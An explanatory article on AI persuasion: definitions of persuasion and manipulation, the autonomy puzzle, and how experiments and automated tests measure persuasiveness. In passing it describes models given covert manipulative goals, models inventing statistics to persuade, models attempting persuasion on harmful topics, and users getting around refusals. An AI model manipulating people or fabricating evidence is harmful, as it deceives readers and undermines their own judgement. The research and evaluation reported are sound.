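# How Persuasive AI-Written Arguments Are, and When Persuasion Violates the Audience's Freedom

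## What it means to persuade, and why the audience's freedom is in question

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs, preferences or actions through what an artificial intelligence (AI) system writes or says to them. Psychologists and political scientists run experiments to measure how well it works, and philosophers ask when it is permissible. In an ordinary case, a woman who drives to work opposes her city's plan to charge cars for entering the centre, and rates her support for it at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. She chats with an AI about the plan for about ten minutes, and it answers her objections. Afterwards she rates her support at 60 and says she would vote for the charge.

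She moved thirty points, but ten minutes' thought about road charges might have shifted her a little without any AI. Experimenters therefore compare people who talked with a persuasive AI to similar people who did not. How the AI changed her mind is a separate question. It may have described what happened to bus times in a city that already charges drivers, or invented the bus times. Its messages may have dwelt on children with asthma until she felt ashamed of her car, or been sent under the name of a neighbour with no stake in the matter. She could end at 60 in every case, so the score doesn't show whether she was treated fairly. Experiments can help here too, since a transcript records what the AI wrote and fact-checkers can verify its claims. But deciding which methods are fair requires an argument about what people owe one another when they try to change each other's minds.

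### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

"She changed her mind" can mean several things. The plainest is that her beliefs changed. People believe something when they regard it as true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). The driver, for example, may have come to believe that the charge would make buses faster. Philosophers treat belief as one of several attitudes people can take to the same proposition, so one person may hope that something is true while another doubts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life.

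Psychologists use the word "attitude" differently. In *The Psychology of Attitudes* (1993), which supplied a standard definition, Eagly and Chaiken describe an attitude as a tendency that people express by "evaluating a particular entity with some degree of favor or disfavor". Most research on persuasion uses this sense, in which the driver's attitude to the charge is how far she is for or against it. Eagly and Chaiken also distinguish the inner tendency from the responses that express it. Her 60 is a response, which she might have given out of politeness or because she guessed what the researcher wanted.

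An intention is a commitment to act. The review *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (2022), using wording from earlier work, describes it as an instruction to oneself. Behaviour is what the person then does, such as voting or signing a petition.

Any of these can change without the others. The driver may accept that buses would speed up and still oppose the charge, because she thinks it unfair to people on low wages. Or she may come to favour the charge but form no intention to vote for it. In the theory of planned behaviour, which psychologists use to predict what people will do, intention depends on more than attitude. *The utility of the integrated behavior change model* lists two further inputs, the social pressure people perceive and how easy or hard they expect the action to be. If everyone on her street hates the charge, or the polling station is across town, she may not intend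 to vote for it even if her attitude improves. She may also fully intend to vote and then forget. Even when a campaign strengthens people's intentions, their behaviour tends to change by less. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong*, a study of vaccination against swine flu, criticises earlier research for neglecting this gap. Behaviour can also change alone. Once the city starts charging, the driver may leave her car at home without changing her views. Anyone who reads that an AI "changed minds" therefore has reason to ask which of these the researchers measured.

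### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether or not the means are fair. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way, to cover appeals to evidence, appeals to people's biases, and mixtures of the two. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) uses it more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. The broad sense is more convenient for reading experiments, because a researcher can establish that people changed their answers before anybody has judged how the AI got them to do it. Persuasion by fair means can be called legitimate persuasion. Its clearest form is rational persuasion, which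 works through relevant facts and sound reasons, as when a colleague shows you the timetable and you decide to take the earlier train.

Most writers class threats as coercion, the use of force or threats to control what a person does, though threats are also communication and a few writers count them as persuasion. The stock example, which Kiener uses in *Coercion*, is the robber's "Your money or your life". The robber makes handing over the money the victim's only way to stay alive, and the victim can be thinking clearly when she complies. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes coercion by the way it leaves the victim only one acceptable option and relies on her to choose it rationally. Coercion is also poorly suited to changing beliefs. A threat could get the driver to sign a petition for the charge, but it probably wouldn't convince her that the charge is a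 good idea.

A provisional definition of manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor legitimate persuasion. Suppose a friend wants you at his party and lists everything he has ever done for you until you feel too guilty to stay at home. He has manipulated you without threatening you or giving you a good reason to think you would enjoy the party. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

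The provisional definition depends on the word "legitimate", and philosophers dispute what it should cover. Some think influence is illegitimate when it is hidden, others when it relies on trickery or pressure. Influence can fall short of rational persuasion and still be innocent. Dressing up for a job interview gives the interviewer very little evidence about how the candidate will work, yet almost nobody would call it manipulation. Real attempts at persuasion also often combine rational persuasion with other kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about his body.

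Selecting facts is a harder case, because every sentence a persuader writes may be true while the choice of sentences misleads. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation raises this worry even about nutrition labels, which state only facts. A barrister also selects facts, but the jury knows which side hired the barrister, while the driver may not know that anyone selected facts for her.

Fair persuasion does not guarantee a good result, either. In another example from El-Sayed and colleagues, sound reasons persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Conversely, a guilt trip may get a smoker to quit. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "process harm", the damage that manipulation does to a person's deliberation regardless of the result, from "outcome harm", the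 damage that follows when the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interest.

### How a language model comes to argue for a side

The AI in the driver's conversation is most likely a large language model (LLM), a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. To train it, the developer runs the program over an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers, possibly billions of them, to improve its predictions. At this stage, the program can continue a text but is unreliable in conversation. Further training, called post-training, turns it into a chatbot that answers questions, keeps to a certain tone and refuses some requests. Developers can also use post-training to make a model more persuasive.

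Getting a finished model to take a side usually requires no further training. Whoever sets up the chatbot writes a system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user normally never sees. They might write that the model is talking with a local voter and should win the voter over to the congestion charge with short, friendly messages. Users can give such instructions too. A campaign volunteer can ask a public chatbot for the most convincing letter it can write in favour of the charge, then post it to the driver under his own name. El-Sayed and colleagues count it as AI persuasion both when the chatbot talks to the driver directly and when a person passes on its letter word for word.

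A few sentences in a prompt can change how a model tries to persuade people. Every prompt that Akbulut and colleagues wrote for Google's model Gemini 3 Pro gave it a goal to pursue covertly. One version directed the model to use particular manipulative tactics. The other named no tactics and told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive the person. The model may still be more or less manipulative than its prompt directs, because post-training leaves habits that a prompt does not fully override. A researcher who wants to know how the model tried to persuade someone therefore has to read the conversation as well as the prompt.

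### The puzzle about freedom

Suppose now that the AI did nothing underhand. The driver reads about the bus times, checks the figures, finds no mistake in the reasoning, and notices that she believes the charge would work. She never decided to believe it, and people do not seem able to decide what they believe. Most people could not sincerely believe by this evening that their city contains no cars, even if they were offered a large sum to do so. Philosophers call the view that people cannot believe something simply by deciding to *doxastic involuntarism*. If it is correct, the better an argument is, the less choice it seems to leave its audience, and a good argument seems to leave none. The AI has then changed the driver's mind in a way she did not choose and perhaps could not have refused, which in most other settings would be a reason to complain. Yet giving people reasons is the standard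 example of respectful influence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls rational persuasion ethically unproblematic in general because it respects a person's autonomy, and gives the example of an AI assistant that encourages a user to exercise by explaining the benefits for the heart.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a strong argument "forces someone to a belief", whether or not the person wants to hold it (quoted in Schmidtz's *Robert Nozick*, 2002). He was half joking, and he admitted that the penalty for resisting is weak, since people who don't mind being called "irrational" can keep their old opinion. But he also asked, about colleagues who set out to compel agreement, "Is that a nice way to behave toward someone?" (quoted in Reason's *Explaining Nozick*, 1982). He took the worry seriously enough to look for a way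 of doing philosophy that did not aim at the reader's assent.

Even people who favor argument tend to describe it as a force. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom El-Sayed and colleagues cite, held that "no force except that of the better argument" should count in ideal deliberation. Textbooks often define persuasion as requiring that the audience have some freedom, and El-Sayed and colleagues separate it from coercion partly on the grounds that people can, at least in theory, resist it. A proof that 17 is prime is hard to classify this way. Anyone who follows the proof will believe its conclusion, but it would be odd to say that the teacher who presented it had coerced the class.

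Part of the difficulty may come from treating freedom and autonomy as the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) draws the usual distinction. Freedom concerns whether a person can act without constraint, and autonomy whether the desires and values behind the action are the person's own. Being autonomous means governing oneself, which requires independence from manipulation by others and some competence at self-rule. On some accounts, that competence is the capacity to respond to reasons. Applied to belief, autonomy means governing what one believes by one's own assessment of the reasons for and against it. A person can be autonomous in general but not on one subject, like the addicted smoker in the encyclopedia's example. The driver who checked the figures may not have freely chosen her conclusion, but she made the assessment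 herself. The driver whose figures the AI invented also made an assessment, but the AI had already undermined it. This difference may not be enough to answer Nozick, since one might still object to someone else prompting one's assessment for their own purposes.

### What AI changes

Politicians, advertisers and parents have always raised the same two questions, how much they change people's minds and by what means. AI makes both more pressing, partly because it is cheap. A campaign that wants a thousand human canvassers has to find, train and pay them, and they get tired. Once a chatbot is running, another conversation costs little and can start at any hour, alongside thousands of others, so even a small average effect could matter if enough people take part. Getting them to take part is a separate problem, and Simon argues that attention is the scarcer resource.

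Conversation also differs from a leaflet or a broadcast because, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, an AI system can adjust its approach to each reply. If the driver dismisses the bus times, the system can bring up her parking costs next. Over a long conversation, these adjustments may be too small for her to notice. Any good teacher fits reasons to the listener, but the same responsiveness would help a manipulator find the listener's weak spot. Nobody is likely to be checking which is happening, because there are far too many conversations for people to review.

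AI persuasion seems to differ most from older forms in how much control one person can have over it. A campaign with a thousand canvassers relies on people who can complain, depart from the script or tell a newspaper what is in it. If the campaign uses a thousand copies of a chatbot instead, they all work from the same prompt, and whoever edits that prompt can make every later conversation argue the opposite case the same day, unless post-training has led the model to refuse. Each voter sees only their own conversation and cannot compare it with what the AI wrote to their neighbours.

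Under this arrangement, it is also unclear who, if anyone, is manipulating her when things go wrong. Many accounts of manipulation require an intention to lead the target astray. A developer may have asked only for results, and the model, which on most views has no human-like intentions, may have produced the guilt trip without being told to.

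## How persuasiveness is measured

If researchers randomly assign some people to talk with the AI persuader and others to do something unrelated, comparing the two groups can show the AI's average effect, but not how much of the driver's own move was due to the AI.

### A randomised experiment, step by step

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes several experiments of this kind. Each persuadee (the person whose mind someone is trying to change) first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control condition, a version of ChatGPT that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, the persuadees rated the proposal again.

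Random assignment matters because people who choose to argue about politics with a chatbot probably differ from people who don't. If a computer draws the groups by lot, they should be alike on average in age, stubbornness and everything else, including things no researcher thought to ask about. Both groups also answer the same question twice and live through the same week's news. These influences should affect the second rating equally in each group, so subtracting one average from the other removes them:

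$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average rating after the conversation. Suppose that 1,000 people talk with an AI that argues for the congestion charge (the treated group) and another 1,000 chat with it about gardening (the control group). Both groups start at an average of 44. The treated group ends at 54 and the control group at 46. The control group rose by 2 points without discussing the charge, perhaps because the first question made them think about it. The effect is therefore 54 − 46 = 8 points, whereas a study without a control group would have reported 10. This effect is an average, so the AI's arguments may have moved everyone by 8 points, or moved one person in ten by 80 and the rest not at all.

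If the researchers repeated the experiment with different people, they would get a slightly different number. The size of the change depends on the size of the groups and on how widely people's answers vary, which is measured by the standard deviation (SD). With an SD of 25 points in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(25²/1000 + 25²/1000), or about 1.12 points. The 95% confidence interval, the usual way of expressing this uncertainty, extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.2 points, either side of 8.

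Most of that spread comes from differences in opinion that existed before people saw the AI's argument. People who hated the charge beforehand mostly still dislike it afterwards, so a researcher who knows the first rating can predict much of the second. If the correlation between the two ratings is *r*, the spread left to explain is the SD multiplied by √(1 − *r*²). With a correlation of 0.8, the SD falls from 25 points to 15, and the interval narrows to about 1.3 points either side. To get the same precision without the first ratings, the researcher would need nearly 2,800 people in each group.

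The first rating also allows a correction for bad luck in the draw:

$$\text{adjusted effect} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}) - b\,(\bar{X}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{X}_{\text{control}})$$

In this formula $\bar{X}$ is a group's average first rating, and *b* is how many points higher the second rating tends to be for each extra point on the first. Both invented groups started at 44, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 8. If the treated group had started at 46 and *b* were 0.8, the researcher would subtract 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the first rating in this way, and also for the policy under discussion and how many conversations the persuadee had already had, since most people took part more than once.

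### Why headline figures cannot be ranked

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI systems had already reached human-level or even superhuman performance in politics, marketing, public health, e-commerce and charitable giving. But success might mean a changed opinion in politics and a sale in e-commerce, and even researchers who study the same outcome often report it in different units.

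Readers who saw the invented experiment's result reported in different units would probably not guess that it was the same result. With an SD of 25, its 8 points equal 0.32 SD. Researchers who pool studies in a meta-analysis often convert results to SDs so that they can combine different scales, but the converted figure depends on the audience as well as the persuader. Among people whose answers had an SD of only 16, the same 8 points would be 0.5 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 44% of the controls and 56% of the treated group end above the midpoint of 50, so the AI has raised the share of supporters by roughly 13 percentage points. And if an older chatbot had moved answers by 5.3 points, its developer could advertise the new one as "51% more persuasive".

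Relative gains are the easiest of these to misread, because they leave out the starting point. For example, an effect that doubles from half a point to one point is still so small that hardly anyone would notice it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report their results in several units. Across their first two studies, talking with the AI raised agreement by 13.9 points compared with the control chat. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it. The second figure isn't directly comparable to the first because it covers only opponents, some of whom may have started just below the midpoint and needed to move only slightly to count as supporters. It also includes any opponents who would have switched after the control chat.

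In a separate experiment, persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control condition, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was therefore more than three times as large, a difference of about 15 pence per person. Neither figure can be compared with 13.9 points of agreement, because a point of agreement isn't equivalent to any fixed number of pence. Converting both results to SDs would make them look comparable, but they would still measure different things.

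### What can distort the result

Some participants answer to please the researcher. A neutral control chat about gardening only partly corrects for this, because only the participants who have just read fifteen minutes of arguments for the congestion charge know which answer would please. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring something that costs participants money, like the donations, or by asking again much later.

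Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations. Among the people who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still distinguishable from zero. They argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please. That seems right for the remaining 1.9 points. The other 11 points may have been real changes of opinion that faded, or partly polite answers, and a follow-up survey can't separate the two.

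Regression to the mean affects studies that recruit people for their extreme views, such as experiments on believers in conspiracy theories. People's answers vary a little from day to day, so a group selected for very high ratings will include some who happened to answer higher than usual. When asked again, they will tend to drift back towards their normal answers even if nothing has persuaded them. A control group selected by the same rule drifts back just as far, so subtracting its change from the treatment group's change removes the error. A study that reports only the change from before to after doesn't correct for this drift and may overstate the chatbot's effect.

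A persuadee who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by at most 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose first rating was at the 25th percentile and only 3.7 points among those at the 75th, and they suggest that limited room to rise may be part of the reason. To adjust for this limit, researchers sometimes divide each person's change by the largest change that was possible. A move from 90 to 95 then counts the same as a move from 20 to 60, since each covers half the available distance. The result is a share of the possible change, so it can't be compared directly with a change in points.

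Drop-out can undo the benefits of random assignment. Suppose that, in the invented experiment, 100 of the 1,000 treated people were so irritated by the AI that they closed the window before the second rating, and that they would have averaged 34. The remaining 900 average 54, but all 1,000 would have averaged 52, so the researcher reports an effect of 8 points when the true effect is 6. Drop-out can bias the result in this way when people leave one group more than the other, or for different reasons. In the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5% of persuadees left before giving a final answer, and in two of them the rate differed between conditions. The researchers calculated worst-case limits by removing the most favourable or least favourable answers from the group that kept more people. Within these limits, the AI's lead over human persuaders remained above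 zero.

The choice of issues can affect measured persuasiveness as much as the choice of AI. A chatbot will probably move opinion more on an obscure planning rule than on abortion, so a researcher who picks obscure topics will tend to report greater persuasiveness. Even among the ten policies that Hackenburg and colleagues used, the AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. They let champion debaters choose the policies, which should have favoured the humans.

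Finally, the size of an effect depends on what it is compared with. An AI can look impressive because the human text it competes with is weak. In the same set of experiments, the AI's lead shrank by almost half when elite debaters replaced randomly recruited crowd workers. The control group also has to be large enough and similar enough to serve as a baseline. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that AI persuaders moved people more than control dialogues did in all three of its groups, which used set topics, topics the participants chose, and speech. But those groups include 162 of the 171 participants, which seems to leave nine for the control dialogues. The people who chose their own topics also talked for two to ten turns, while the controls had exactly four. These differences make it hard to know what caused the extra movement.

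### Ratings of how persuasive a text seems

A cheaper method is to show people a text and ask how persuasive it is, or which of two texts is more persuasive. This measures their opinion of the text, not whether it changed their minds. An opponent of the congestion charge may admire a well-made argument for it and remain opposed, and a supporter may rate highly an argument that would persuade nobody.

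Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, compared ratings of persuasiveness with a stricter test of argument. Thirteen students and nine AI set-ups debated British politics on a platform with formal rules, under which a debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. The researchers then showed excerpts to 3,234 crowd workers and asked which debater had made the more persuasive arguments. All nine AI set-ups ranked above all thirteen students. When debaters were ranked by who had won under the rules, the AI set-ups dropped substantially and the students were competitive. The crowd workers often disagreed with one another, though their combined ranking was stable. Neither ranking measures whether anyone's opinion changed.

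de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, asked participants for both kinds of answer. People who debated a version of GPT-4 that followed a set of debating rules gave its persuasive skills an average of 3.8 out of 5, yet only 11% said they had changed their minds. The sample was tiny, at 28 debates, so 11% is about three people. Still, it shows how a persuader can earn good marks from an audience that mostly stays where it was.

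Ratings can also fail to distinguish between qualities that researchers want to measure separately. After the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked persuadees 14 questions about what their partner had done, such as whether it had stirred their emotions or given them facts about the charity's impact. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all 14. The researchers warn that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

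OpenAI used ratings to test how persuasive its o1 model was, and reported the results in the model's 2024 system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model). The test uses posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Models write replies to existing posts, and human raters score both these replies and the ones that forum users wrote. The published figure is the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply outscores a randomly chosen human one. A figure of 80% would mean that raters usually preferred the AI's reply, not that the AI changed 80% of minds, since the people who wrote the posts never took part.

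### Tests without a human audience

Developers release new models faster than researchers can recruit thousands of volunteers, and ethics committees are unlikely to approve experiments in which a chatbot defrauds people. Many researchers therefore measure persuasiveness without human participants. The review *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* counts 30 fully automated methods in 27 papers. In some, a second language model judges which text is more persuasive. In others, a language model plays the person being persuaded, and the method either asks for its opinion before and after a conversation or uses a simple rule to check whether it did what the persuader wanted.

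Two games from the same OpenAI system card illustrate the last approach. In MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist and tries to persuade a simulated target to give it some of the target's 100 dollars. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get another model to say a secret codeword without that model noticing.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, developed two measures of persuasion. The shift value is how far an opinion moves in the direction the persuader wants, and the successful persuasion rate is the share of persuadees who move that way at all. They first used these measures with human participants on nine controversial topics and found that more capable models tended to be more persuasive. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated this work in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, testing ten newer models on a simulated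 voter. The average shift ranged from 2.69 for GPT-5.2 to 5.21 for Gemini 3 Pro, and success rates ranged from 82% to 99%. Because any shift above zero counts as a success, a high success rate doesn't imply a large change of opinion.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often each of the ten models could manipulate a simulated voter's choice. The models' success rates ranged from 65% to 94%. ByteDance's model Doubao had the highest success rate at swinging votes but the lowest at shifting opinions, so its ranking depended on which test was used.

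This kind of reversal is common. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests, including both OpenAI games, on the same fifteen models. If the tests measured one ability, they should rank the models in roughly the same order, but seven different models came first on at least one test. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings, agreement among the eight reliable tests averaged 0.25. Most of that agreement came from placing the smallest models near the bottom. Among the five most capable models, which developers and regulators worry about most, the average was 0.00.

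Part of the explanation is that models decline some tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. Other refusals were harder to spot. In a test that told models to write a convincing paragraph for a false answer to a factual question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the false answer, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A low score on a manipulation test may therefore mean that a model persuades poorly, or that it persuades very well but usually declines. These cases call for different precautions, because users who get around the second model's refusals can use it to persuade people very effectively.

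The Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal and colleagues published in 2025, measures this willingness separately by recording whether a model tries to persuade a simulated user on a harmful topic, regardless of whether the user is persuaded. According to a summary by Dementaviciute and colleagues, models differ widely, and they often attempt persuasion on harmful topics that they would refuse to help with directly. A high score is a reason to doubt a model's safeguards, but not evidence that the model would convince anyone.

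A higher score on a test of honest persuasion may mainly reflect greater general capability. In one such test, a model argues for a social or political claim, and a simulated persuadee rates its agreement with the claim before and after. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that this test ranked the fifteen models in nearly the same order as a combined test of general knowledge and instruction-following, with a correlation of 0.90.

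How well these tests predict effects on people depends on what the language model stands in for. Models are fairly good at judging which of two texts is better. In one of the nine tests, a judge model compares two written justifications, and it agreed with human verdicts 77% of the time. Whole debates seem to be harder to judge. de Wynter and Yuan had professional annotators and four models pick the winners of the same debates. The annotators called 24% of the debates draws, while no model did so in more than 4%. The models also favoured the second debater, an AI, in 62% of cases, compared with 37% for the annotators. However, the annotators agreed only moderately with each other on who had won, so their verdicts are not a firm standard for assessing the models.

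Models do worst when they have to predict whether a person will change their mind. On the forum ChangeMyView, users award a "delta" to replies that change their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of these replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The models were asked to play the poster and decide whether each reply had changed "their" view. They were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of these may not be real errors, since a poster can be persuaded by a reply without awarding a delta. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, which suggests that they share a way of judging that people don't. For example, the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while replies that brought in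 new material did better with the human posters.

The errors also ran in different directions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted many arguments that had not persuaded the real author, and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 rejected many that had. Replacing one simulated persuadee with another could therefore make the same persuader look stronger or weaker. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model on 9,566 records of human behaviour to make it harder to persuade, its average opinion shift fell by 62%, although the persuaders had not changed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* describes a simulator intended to be more realistic. It breaks each message into separate claims, updates a numerical estimate of what the persuadee believes, and only then writes a reply. Until such simulators reproduce the shifts that experiments find in real people, a five-point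 shift in a simulated voter is no basis for expecting the same shift in a human voter.

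## Experiments with single AI-written messages

Suppose the driver gets a 200-word AI-written letter in favour of the congestion charge instead of chatting with an AI. She reads it and rates the plan again. She can't ask where the bus times came from, and the sender never learns that she cares more about parking. Researchers call this a one-shot or static design, and most early experiments on AI persuasion used it. It resembles the posts and leaflets that campaigns already send. It is also easier to control than a conversation, in which every participant reads something different. Researchers can correct a fixed text before anyone reads it, show the same words to hundreds of people, and compare it with a human's text of the same length.

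Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes three early surveys by Robb Willer's team. Participants read messages in favour of policies such as a smoking ban or a carbon tax, and a control group read about something unrelated. The AI and human messages changed readers' opinions by similar, fairly small amounts. Without knowing who had written each message, readers credited the human ones with good stories and the AI ones with clear facts and logic.

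### Anthropic's 2024 experiment

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote opposing claims about each, 56 in all. Three participants per claim wrote arguments of about 250 words, with a bonus promised to the most persuasive author. Five of Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated it again. In total, 3,832 people took part.

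Each new generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last. The newest model, Claude 3 Opus, scored slightly below the human writers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Most readers either kept their original rating or raised it by one point.

In the control condition, participants read arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed. So people did not raise their scores after reading just any argument. But knowing when water freezes gives people a reason to keep their rating, and someone who has never thought about space ethics has no such reason. The control therefore can't show how much of the change on open questions came from a wish to please or from answering the same question twice.

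Durmus and colleagues gave the models four prompts. One asked for a compelling case, one for a mixture of rhetorical appeals, and one for logical reasoning. The fourth let the model make up facts, statistics and sources, and it produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Each model's published score averages all four prompts, so a quarter of the arguments behind the "roughly as persuasive as humans" result were written under a prompt that allowed fabrication. A reader with no quick way to check a figure, like the driver whose bus times were invented, may be moved by a false one as easily as by a true one. Similarly, The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the most convincing models in later experiments with conversations were much less accurate than average.

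Later studies also found AI-written messages to be about as persuasive as those by amateur writers. They gave less support to the apparent trend of models becoming ever more persuasive.

### Whether bigger models persuade better

Anthropic's comparison couldn't isolate the effect of size, because a new generation of Claude also differs from the old one in its training data and post-training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They compared 24 models and gave all the open ones the same post-training. The smallest model had 70 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), according to Bocconi University. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret and which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion. The models wrote 720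 messages on ten American political issues, and 25,982 adults gave their opinion after reading either a message or nothing.

A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. The gain from size followed a logarithmic curve:

$$\text{extra effect} = 1.26 \times \ln(k)$$

Here *k* is how many times larger one model is than another. Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points, whatever its starting size, so adding 300 billion parameters to a 300-billion-parameter model has the same effect as adding 1 billion to a 1-billion-parameter model.

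The study first circulated in 2024 as *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, which described the leading models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size. The published version says "only slightly". Both phrases seem to understate the fitted curve, in which a tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 points, half the effect of the average model. They fit the direct comparisons better, since Qwen1.5-7B, with only 7 billion parameters, did about as well as the two leading models.

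A logarithmic curve never stops rising, so Hackenburg and colleagues needed other evidence to predict a ceiling. They scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. This score predicted persuasiveness, while length, emotional language and moral language did not. After they adjusted for the score, model size no longer made a significant difference. Small models apparently persuaded less because their messages strayed from the topic or argued badly for the assigned side, and the leading models already had perfect scores. The researchers concluded that larger models would not make single messages much more persuasive, and estimated a ceiling of about 12 points. However, they had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, and it rests on correlations. They also thought that training a model to persuade, which they had not tried, might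 raise the ceiling.

Experiments with conversations have since supported the earlier doubts about the importance of model size, because post-training and prompting increased persuasiveness more than adding parameters did. But a limit on how persuasive single messages can be doesn't apply to AI persuasion in general, since talking with an AI in those experiments was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message, according to The Decoder.

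### Fitting the message to the reader

Campaigns have long hoped that a message based on personal data would work better than a general one, and a language model can write a different letter for every voter. Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether such tailoring helps in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). Argyle, Busby and colleagues report in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that this study found little gain from tailoring, but that other researchers have found significant benefits.

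Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that drew on their earlier survey answers. Two further groups had six-turn conversations. Every approach moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly more persuasive than the others. The researchers had expected the tailored message to outperform the generic one, and the conversations to outperform both.

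This counts against a large benefit from tailoring, but the researchers could have missed a modest one. They had enough participants to detect a difference of 2 points. If a generic message moves people by 3 points, a tailored message could be 50% more persuasive and add only 1.5 points. The same limit may explain why they found no advantage from tailoring in conversations.

They also had a model summarise the main argument of every text, and the summaries for tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. The researchers wanted this overlap so they could vary the approach while holding the content steady, but it means they mostly tested a change of presentation. A campaign that knew the driver's son had asthma would probably choose a different argument for her, which could matter more than rephrasing the same one.

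A persuader can also try to sound like someone on the reader's own side. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4 write as a partisan Democrat or Republican without naming a party. The 4,955 participants, split almost evenly between the two parties, read messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged. Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were no more persuasive on average than messages in the other party's voice or GPT-4's ordinary messages. Among the exceptions, arguments that elections are rigged gained about 4 points when the voice matched the reader's party. Poor mimicry may explain the average result, since readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time.

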